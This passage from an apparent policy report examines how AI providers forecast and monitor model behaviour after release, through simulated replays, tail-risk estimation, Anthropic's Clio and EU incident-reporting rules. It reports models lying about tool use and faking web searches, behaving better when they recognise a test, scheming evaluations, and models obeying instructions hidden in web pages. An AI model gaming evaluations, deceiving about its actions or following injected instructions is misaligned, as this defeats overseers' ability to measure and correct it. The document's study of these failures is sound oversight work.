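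OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 behaviours the researchers tracked for GPT-5.4, including those with the best and worst forecasts.

| Behaviour | Observed with the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
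|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly, even though the rate had tripled. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web, was too low by a factor of 21. Based on that forecast, OpenAI would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear when its rate was about to triple.

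The researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Both methods covered 13 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of them, and the existing tests did so for 7.

The replays did less well against a much simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours and a worse one for nine, and were no more accurate overall. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a provider cannot know before release which cases those will be.

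The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also not quite a test before release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March, before the model came out, but improved their method after release and replaced the forecasts in April. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to them. The first set did better than the existing tests, but not by a statistically significant margin.

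To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging for a provider replacing one chat model with another, because it can fix software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The researchers caution that their results do not show how well the method would work if what a model can do in a product changed suddenly.

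Replays are harder when the model uses tools, because a new model may open a file that its predecessor didn't, and the old conversation won't contain that file's contents. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used Codex, the researchers instead had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the second model didn't have the extra material, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

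OpenAI could do this because it had its own employees' code. In the legal-research example, a model provider would need the law firm's documents and the court website as they stood during each session. It could get them only with help from the legal-technology company, if at all.

Researchers outside the company can also use replays. Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Old conversations from a different group of users were therefore useful for estimating common failures in a chat product, though nobody has shown this for agents.

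### When a model recognises a test

Replays also have the advantage of looking like real use, which matters if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary uses but only 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. The measured rate would be about 0.3%, roughly a seventh of the true one. Running more trials would make this estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

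Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell evaluations from real use by asking it to classify transcripts of its own work. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

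A model may recognise a test when asked without behaving differently because of it, so the researchers also examined the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. In tests for scheming, where a model might secretly pursue its own aims, this reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. A monitoring model also rated this awareness as affecting the model's decisions far more in those tests than in real use. OpenAI has separately reported that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

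Reusing a test can make the problem worse. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a set of Anthropic's tests that closely resembled material used to train Sonnet 4.5. Over the later stages of training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%. If a provider builds one mock hiring assistant and uses it on every new model, including during training, good scores may predict behaviour in real use less well each year.

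Monitoring can help even when a provider has to invent the task, because real instructions and documents from products already in use would make mock-ups more convincing. Providers have a reason to collect this material because Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires them to match the expected use context.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Replays cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million uses a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including even one case of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

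In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) look for more information in trials that do not fail. The rule of three treats all such trials alike, but some come closer to failure than others. A model may refuse one dangerous request every time and answer another once in a thousand attempts. The researchers estimate the probability of a dangerous answer to each test query, then use the ten highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

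If *p* is the probability of a bad answer, they convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, the method assumes a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

The values of *a* and *b* come from the test queries, and extending the line gives the forecast. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log *p* by the same fraction. Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁴, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent goes from −4 to −3, which is three-quarters of its size, so it should be −2.25 for 10,000 queries and about −1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a harmful answer about 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the worst query in the test.

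Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), which suggests that a minority missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

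A second experiment comes closer to forecasting how a model will behave across different products. The researchers had a model write 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Using results from at most 1,000 sets, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice that any set would produce among tens of thousands. The average error was 0.05, rising to 0.14 on questions where none of the tested sets had made the bad choice more likely than not.

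The method successfully predicted behaviour under untested instructions from behaviour under tested ones. But a model wrote all the instructions to the same brief, and none of the imagined assistants had tools or customers' data. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, with the same kinds of query in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ.

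*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be far too low if real use contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. For all eleven models they tried, the forecast underestimated the chance that a reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. Hidden instructions on a web page could cause the same problem. If no test page contains them, the ten highest scores all come from other dangers, and extending the line will not reveal this one. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make such forecasts more accurate, which improved the results in their experiments.

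Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each request. They sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct statistically for the difference, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model. Asking each request only once can greatly understate the risk. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

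Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. They could still use a set of tested requests to predict average and worst-case harm on new ones. But a downstream product often rewrites a user's request or surrounds it with other text, so a probability measured on the model alone may be badly wrong for the product.

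Tests that search directly for failures can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that automated attacks find severe failures by moving away from ordinary prompts.

### What old traffic can replace

Monitoring clearly improves these tests. It supplies the conversations for a replay, and comparing forecasts with results after release shows how far to trust the next forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trials, and updating their forecasts while a model is in use. A replay could reasonably replace some handwritten tests for common failures in a chat product that is not changing much. But OpenAI itself calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial tests and targeted work on rare risks.

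A provider also needs relevant traffic to replay. In the legal-research example, conversations from May would contain searches and draft memos but no logins to court websites, because the browser arrived in June. By November the provider could test the successor model on the browser sessions, if it had access to them. Only a mock-up could have supplied evidence in advance about the model that lawyers were using in June. Williams and colleagues accept that even a replay that deliberately oversampled dangerous cases would be insufficient if a new tool creates rare risks that old conversations do not bring out.

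The poor agreement between integrations is a reason to distrust a short list of tests, but it does not show that a provider would learn more by waiting for evidence from real use. Srinivasan and colleagues found the 59-point gap using synthetic patient records. If a hospital had used the same software, the missed cases would have appeared in its patients' records, which the model provider does not see.

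## What usage data show and what providers cannot see

When a downstream product uses a model that the provider hosts, the provider's servers receive each request and generate the reply. The provider could study these exchanges to learn how people use its model in real products, without a mock-up. But no staff could read millions of messages a day, many customers would object if they tried, and some use of the model never reaches the provider's servers.

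### How a provider can study conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations while keeping their contents private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, recording things like its topic and language. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
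3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private information.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones, for analysts to explore.

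*CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from summaries like these, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. They found no groups with private information in its output for 5,000 real conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, a provider could process 100 million a day for about $49,000, so cost is probably not the main obstacle, although long agent sessions would be more expensive.

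The minimum number of accounts is a bigger problem for monitoring integrations. A consumer chat service has millions of accounts, but a downstream provider may send all its customers' requests through one. The legal-research product could send a million requests in which the model logs in to court websites, and Clio would discard them all because they came from a single account. Clio also treats anything that identifies a small organisation, such as a 15-person business, as private. These rules protect customers, but they also hide changes in a single product that a model provider might need to notice.

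### How Anthropic uses Clio for safety

Anthropic relaxes these rules when it looks for misuse. Its safety team runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The team runs this version on consumer chat and some API traffic, so it could in principle spot one downstream product behaving unusually. All the examples Tamkin and colleagues published come from consumer chat.

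Clio complements Anthropic's classifiers by showing patterns that are not visible in any single conversation, such as many accounts requesting near-identical spam. It can also reveal the classifiers' errors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

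But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information. A provider that used the same classifiers to monitor the hiring assistant might therefore get many false alarms. Usage data are good at revealing such faults, because few testers would think to check whether a filter for harmful requests flags an ordinary CV.

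Anthropic also used Clio to monitor a new capability, operating a computer desktop, which it added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. It had tested the system for risks beforehand but recognised that it could not anticipate every failure. After release, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was operating a computer, and used the results to improve its safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not say what the earlier tests missed, so it is hard to judge how much the monitoring contributed.

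*Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* acknowledges that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Sampling makes rare behaviour even harder to find. If a provider analyses one conversation in 20 and discards groups smaller than 50, a behaviour has to occur in about 1,000 conversations to have an even chance of appearing in the results.

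### What business traffic shows

Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results. Anthropic has since applied the same approach to business use in its Economic Index reports. In September 2025, it published its first analysis of a large share of its API traffic, which Anthropic (2026) describes as mostly business use. API customers used Claude more for coding and office administration than users of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, did, though coding was common on both.

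Business use is also fairly concentrated. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the ten most common tasks made up 32% of its API traffic in November 2025, up from 28% in its previous report. The top ten on Claude.ai made up 24%. The next report, Anthropic (2026), used data from 5 to 12 February. According to The Decoder (2026), the sample was one million conversations from Claude.ai and the API, and the top ten tasks' share on Claude.ai had fallen to 19%.

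These figures could help a provider decide what to test. Ten well-designed sets of tests would cover the tasks behind almost a third of Anthropic's API traffic. But the risk of a task also depends on the integration. A request to fix code is much more dangerous when it comes from an agent with permission to change a bank's live systems than when it comes from a student in a chat window. The other 68% of traffic also includes the less common tasks, which testers are less likely to think of.

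In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling. A single week can mislead because use changes with the calendar. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A provider that looked only at a week in February would have badly underestimated how much people would rely on its model for tax advice in April. Testing a new model by replaying February's conversations would also have under-represented tax advice.

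The June report also measured how much of the decision-making people left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in the company's chat service or Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. Across all conversations, the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of the difference came from people leaving more decisions to Claude on the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in what they asked for.

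For blog posts, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The choice of model did not explain the whole difference. Among conversations using Anthropic's Sonnet models, Claude still had 0.26 points more autonomy in Claude Code. Anthropic says this suggests that the product probably matters more than the model.

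Before release, a provider could have tested how Claude performs with one prompt or with thirteen, but not whether users of each product would choose one or thirteen. The Economic Index is most useful for questions like this. It was designed to study the economy, so it gives much more information about what people ask Claude to do than about how often Claude fails or causes harm.

### What agents do through the API

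A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 is more relevant to integrations because it examined what agents do with their tools. It covered 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from Anthropic's API, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki.pages.dev. A tool call is a model's request for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a file or send an email. The researchers also studied Claude Code.

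TechRadar reports that software engineering accounted for about half of the API's tool calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for only a few percent. But share of use is a poor guide to risk. An agent that moves money may deserve more testing than one that formats code, even if it makes far fewer tool calls.

Only 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, according to an unofficial summary at learn-anthropic.pages.dev. This suggests that the typical action can be undone, but at 100 million tool calls a day, the same rate would mean 800,000 irreversible actions daily. Most of these may be harmless, since even sending an ordinary email is irreversible. The figure is only a rough guide because Claude classified the actions and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the calls by hand.

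The researchers also found that people's use of agents was changing quickly. TechRadar reports that Claude Code's autonomous runs had grown from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes in three months, and that new models did not fully explain the increase. Pre-release tests can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same. Under the Code, a material change in use is a reason to update the Model Report, and a provider with this sort of data could at least notice such a change in its own product.

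The study's API data covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could see only individual tool calls and could not reconstruct whole sessions. They could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but Claude Code is only one product, and people mostly use it for software engineering. A provider therefore has the least context for the integrations it knows least about.

### What a provider can see by each route

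How much a provider can observe depends on how its model reaches users. The table separates the content of requests and replies from metadata (facts about a request, such as its time, length and account).

| Route | What the model provider can see | Covered by Anthropic's studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own product | Content of whole sessions, including actions the product takes | Yes, mainly for individual users |
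| Its own API | Content of each request and reply, including tool calls | Partly, since September 2025 |
| Its own API, for customers whose data it does not keep | Content while the model is answering, probably only metadata afterwards | No |
| Another company's cloud platform | Whatever the cloud company agrees to share, perhaps only totals | No |
| Downloaded weights on rented servers | Normally nothing, although the server company may hold some data | No |
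| Downloaded weights on private hardware | Nothing | No |

Providers cannot always see all usage even of their own products. Tamkin and colleagues excluded the business versions of Claude.ai from their published results, and some customers have "Zero Retention" agreements that keep their data out of Clio. A classifier could still check these customers' requests as they arrive, without storing them. But if the provider later discovered a new kind of failure, it could not search their past requests for earlier cases.

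Usage data can also miss customers who use a model through a cloud platform, where the cloud company is the host. The API data in Anthropic's March report did not include use of Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex, as PPC Land notes, and the June report also covered only API traffic that went directly through Anthropic. The missing customers are unlikely to be a random sample. A bank or hospital that already keeps its data with a cloud company has an obvious reason to use a model there too, and its mistakes could be particularly serious.

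Stein and colleagues point out that many companies run models with downloadable weights on a cloud provider's servers, so the cloud provider still has usage data. A regulator might be able to get totals from a few large cloud providers even when the model provider has no data.

Together, these gaps can hide most failures from a provider. Suppose 60% of a model's use goes through its provider's own products and API, and a third of that comes from customers whose data the provider does not keep. The provider can then study 40% of use. If it analyses one conversation in 20, it examines only 2% of use. If it recognises half of the failures in that 2%, it detects 1% of all failures, so an average of 100 will have occurred by the time it detects the first. Classifiers that run on every request would do better, but only for problems they were designed to detect.

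### Why a provider can see the reply and miss the harm

Even full access to a product's requests would leave out much of what happens. In the legal-research example, a lawyer asks the product to file a document with a court:

1. The product sends the model the lawyer's request, its own standing instructions and a list of available tools, including the browser.
2. The model replies with a tool call asking the product to click "submit" on the court's website.
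3. The product's software decides whether to carry out the call, perhaps after asking the lawyer.
4. The court's website accepts or rejects the document.
5. Weeks later, the client may lose the case because the document was wrong.

A provider that hosts the model and keeps the data can see the first two steps. The new browser would appear in the list of tools, so the provider could notice when the product added it. The provider might also learn what happened on the website, if the product sends the result back to the model in its next request. But the last step will probably never appear in the provider's data.

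The third step is particularly important because the danger in this product came partly from the lack of human approval. Approval happens in the product's own software, so a request from a product that requires the lawyer's approval before every click could look exactly like one from a product that never requires it. Longer gaps between requests might indicate human approval, since people usually respond more slowly than software, but the provider would have to be looking for them. The provider's Model Report could therefore rest on an assumption about human supervision that the provider cannot confirm from its logs.

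A tool call can also look more harmful than it is. The product may block a dangerous call, or the agent may be working in a test environment where it can't damage real systems. Counting every dangerous tool call as a harm would overstate the problem. The provider needs information from the product to correct an overestimate or an underestimate.

Some harms appear only when many decisions are combined. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition in courtrooms. If the software makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers, and its transcripts become official records, the errors can affect judgments. A model provider might have every transcript and still not know what was said, which group each speaker belonged to or what the judge decided.

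Anthropic has tried to fill part of this gap with a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, described in its June report, which linked their answers to samples of their usage. Respondents put the share of their tasks that AI could do higher than Anthropic's measure based on observed use, which suggests that usage data understate what AI can do in people's jobs. But people in computing jobs made up about 30% of respondents, and because the survey covered only Claude users, it would only by coincidence include an applicant whom a hiring assistant had unfairly rejected.

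### What companies disclose about use and its effects

Outsiders know much less than providers do about how models are used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each sufficient disclosure. The average score was about 41. Companies earned an average of 25% of the available points on the five indicators about usage data and 29% on the seven about impact. The impact indicators include which outside products and businesses use the model most. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

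The table gives the scores of the eight companies in the Index that have signed at least the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

| Company | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 100% | 86% |
| IBM | 80% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% |
| Amazon | 20% | 0% |
| Google | 0% | 29% |
| Mistral | 0% | 14% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |

The scores measure how much companies disclose, not how much they know. Under the Index's rules, a company can earn a point by disclosing that it lacks some information and naming the party that has it. IBM and Writer, which mainly sell to businesses, both disclosed that they lack information from the companies deploying their models about how much people use the models and for what purposes. Writer may therefore know fairly little about its customers' products despite its perfect score, while a company with a low score may have excellent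 data and keep it private.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but this overstates the decline because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators and made some of the others stricter. They also found some real decline, as some companies had stopped publishing information they previously disclosed.

Partnership on AI's more recent *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also covers 13 organisations. It judges that the leading ones made significant progress on sharing usage information between 2025 and 2026, while the rest often lagged behind. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The report also finds that providers prioritise feedback about security over broader safety concerns.

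Publishing more usage statistics would help downstream providers and researchers, who could compare their own experience of a model with the wider pattern. For example, a hiring company that knew few others used the same model to rank applicants would have good reason to test the model more carefully itself. The statistics wouldn't necessarily help the AI Office, which can demand information that companies keep from the public.

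### How to see more without reading everything

The case for more logging is strongest for rare, serious failures, because low visibility delays their detection the most. A provider with full records can also search them for earlier cases once it knows what to look for. But stored records of lawyers' research or patients' symptoms can leak, and staff or governments could misuse them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find Clio invasive despite its protections.

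Clio also has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. One such guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. It is difficult to apply to Clio because Clio produces detailed written descriptions, so Anthropic relies on several layers of protection and on testing them. *CLIOPATRA* shows that such a system needs to protect against deliberate attacks as well as accidental leaks.

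More logging could reduce what a provider sees overall. A law firm may well choose a product that runs an open model on private servers over one that lets the model provider store its research. The provider would then have more data about its least sensitive customers and none about some of its most sensitive ones.

Partnership on AI finds that providers which host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. This seems right for broad patterns, such as the share of use that involves coding. Protecting privacy is harder when monitoring a single product, because the provider has to identify the product before it can ask about the missing approval step. Anthropic's arrangement, in which software analyses the traffic and a few authorised staff review what it flags, is a reasonable way to allow such exceptions to privacy, but it depends on outsiders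 trusting the company to keep them narrow.

Stein and colleagues suggest another option, which is to study only the conversations that people agree to donate. Law firms would probably donate very little, however, and volunteers may not be typical users. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat, the public collection of conversations, contained many requests for image-generation prompts, while another public collection contained more attempts to test models' limits than Claude.ai did.

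A short description of each product is still the most promising compromise for monitoring integrations. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask application developers what their AI requests are intended for and how much those requests use tools, including a web browser. Raman and colleagues propose that companies supplying general-purpose models disclose whom they supply, and that the companies deploying those models disclose information about their users. A model provider could add its own questions, such as which actions nobody can undo and whether a person approves each action, which is the fact the provider's logs are most likely to miss.

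Companies may still object that such answers would help competitors. Stein and colleagues warn that figures on use by industry or region could reveal gaps in the market. Britain's statistics office offers a possible example to follow, since it already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer surveys. Cloud companies could report totals to a regulator, such as how many customers in each industry give a model control of a browser. These reports would cover some of the traffic that model providers cannot see, but the regulator would need to share relevant findings with the providers before they could act.

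Stein and colleagues also recommend that agents carry identifiers, so that people know they are dealing with an AI and which developer is accountable. Suppose the legal-research product's agent identified itself to the court's website. If the agent repeatedly filed the wrong form, the court's staff would know whom to contact, and the provider could learn about a problem that its own data did not show.

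## Reports from downstream providers, users and outside researchers

In the legal-research example, the court's staff would notice a wrongly filed form, but the model provider would learn of it only if someone reported it. Such reports matter even to companies that monitor their own systems closely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

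### Who has to tell the model provider

Measure 9.1 of the Code requires signatories to make it easier for downstream providers, users and others to report information about serious incidents to the signatory or the authorities. Signatories must also review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. According to a recital in Zacherl's copy, this work has to start before anything goes wrong, because by the time a signatory hears of an incident, the relevant information may be scattered across several places, overwritten or lost. For example, after a month the legal-technology company might delete its record of which clicks a lawyer approved.

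But a downstream provider does not have to use the channel, because the Code binds only its signatories. The AI Act does not require this either. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to public authorities, not to the company whose model they use. The legal-research product is probably not high-risk anyway, because lawyers use it rather than courts.

A downstream provider therefore has to report upstream only if its contract says so. A model provider could make reporting a condition of access, and ask for reports of both serious incidents and cases in which the model did something nobody had authorised. The Code does not require such a clause. The clause would be easier to enforce for hosted models than for downloaded weights.

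Model providers are even less likely to hear about near misses. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, and that AI, unlike more mature high-risk fields, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Under the Code, a near miss can be a reason to update a Model Report. But if a lawyer stops the agent just before it files a confidential document publicly, neither the lawyer nor the legal-technology company has to tell the model provider, and the company will probably just rewrite its instructions to the model.

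A downstream provider may also worry that a report will look like an admission of fault. The Code's recitals say that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a statement in a voluntary code would offer little protection to a company whose customers sued it.

### How the 2026 delay affects Articles 72 and 73

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices.

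The postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, while Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, are in Chapter IX. The amended start dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* include no exception for these articles, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* also records that both articles began to apply on that date to systems covered by product safety law. For machinery, however, the Omnibus moves the monitoring and reporting duties into separate rules that should apply by August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

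The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the company behind the hiring assistant could argue that it has no high-risk system, and therefore nothing to report, until December 2027. A cautious company would report anyway, but an authority that wanted to fine a company for not reporting would probably face a difficult case.

National Law Review points out that the Omnibus did not delay the duties of model providers, so they already have to report serious incidents. But the companies most likely to witness these incidents may not have to report them for another year.

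According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems based on a model from the same company or group. The office will receive serious incident reports, so for a product like ChatGPT, one authority should be able to compare what it learns about the product with what it knows about the model. A report about a hiring assistant that uses another company's model would normally go to a national authority, and the model provider might never see it.

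### The AI Office's complaints channel

The AI Office's channel for downstream providers, published on 31 July 2026, is too narrow to get round these gaps. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company can complain if its AI system builds on a general-purpose model and it believes the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. Those articles cover documentation, copyright policy, summaries of training data and, in Article 55, duties for the most advanced models. The company must email a signed form with its reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the complaint.

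Most safety observations would not qualify as grounds for a complaint. Suppose the legal-technology company notices that the model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in web pages. The model provider would want to know, but the behaviour does not show that the provider broke the law. The provider may have assessed the risk properly and judged it acceptable. To complain, the legal-technology company would have to argue that the provider had neglected a duty, such as assessing the risk, and would rarely have the evidence.

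The channel is also not anonymous. PPC Land reports that the provider accused of an infringement can see the file when it exercises its rights of defence, and that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. A company whose whole product depends on one model will probably hesitate to file a complaint against the supplier.

The table compares this channel with the other ways of reporting a problem.

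| Route | Who can use it | What it is for | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's own channel, under Measure 9.1 | Downstream providers, users and others | Information about serious incidents | Up to the provider |
| AI Office channel for downstream providers | Companies whose AI systems build on a general-purpose model | Alleged infringements of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| AI Act Complaints Tool | Individuals and organisations | Alleged infringements involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
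| AI Act Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the companies the AI Office supervises | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |

An applicant unfairly rejected by an independent company's hiring assistant would have to complain to a national authority, because none of the AI Office's three routes suits that complaint. Only the model provider's own channel is meant to bring information directly to the provider, and it depends on people knowing which model a product contains.

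### What outside evaluators can examine and publish

Outside researchers can look for problems without waiting to experience them. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market, with regard to the risk in question
- that version's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem, if they are available
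- the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, along with its reasoning traces if available

Access to the least restricted version is particularly useful. If the ordinary version refuses to help with a cyberattack, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard is blocking it. The least restricted version shows what someone could do with the model after getting past the safeguards. A signatory does not have to provide any of this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for the risk being evaluated.

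Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and must not train their models on material from the tests without permission. They also must not take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats.

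Evaluators must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days, or about six weeks, should be enough for a provider to check a serious finding, but perhaps not to fix the problem and get every customer to update.

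This access covers the model but not the products that contain it. An evaluator who wanted to test the legal-research product would need the cooperation of the legal-technology company, which has made no promise not to sue. Without that cooperation, the evaluator would have to build a mock-up and would have the same trouble making it realistic that the provider had before release. Outside evaluation can find mistakes in the provider's tests, but it is therefore mostly further testing rather than observation of real use.

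The published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not describe this access, and the AI Office is still working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July workshop where the Office proposed a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The experts asked for clarification, including on how to score financial and management independence. The report, published in October, says the Office's views may still change.

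### How researchers disclose a flaw

The Code's limit on publication delays resembles coordinated disclosure in software security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a response and then publishes. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) surveyed ways to disclose flaws in AI and proposed a sample reporting workflow.

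Disclosing a flaw is more complicated when many products share a model. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes a model ignore its standing instructions. Every product that uses the model may have the same flaw, and some downstream providers could block the phrase within a day if they knew about it. But telling thousands of companies makes it harder to keep the flaw from attackers. Measure 3.5 limits how long the model provider can delay publication, but does not require it to warn downstream providers in the meantime.

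Disclosure works best for a flaw that one person can demonstrate. Dai and colleagues point out that bug bounties are usually designed to resolve reports one at a time, so they may not reveal a problem that appears only across many cases. For example, an applicant rejected by the hiring assistant cannot tell from that one result whether it treats older applicants unfairly.

### Combining many people's experiences

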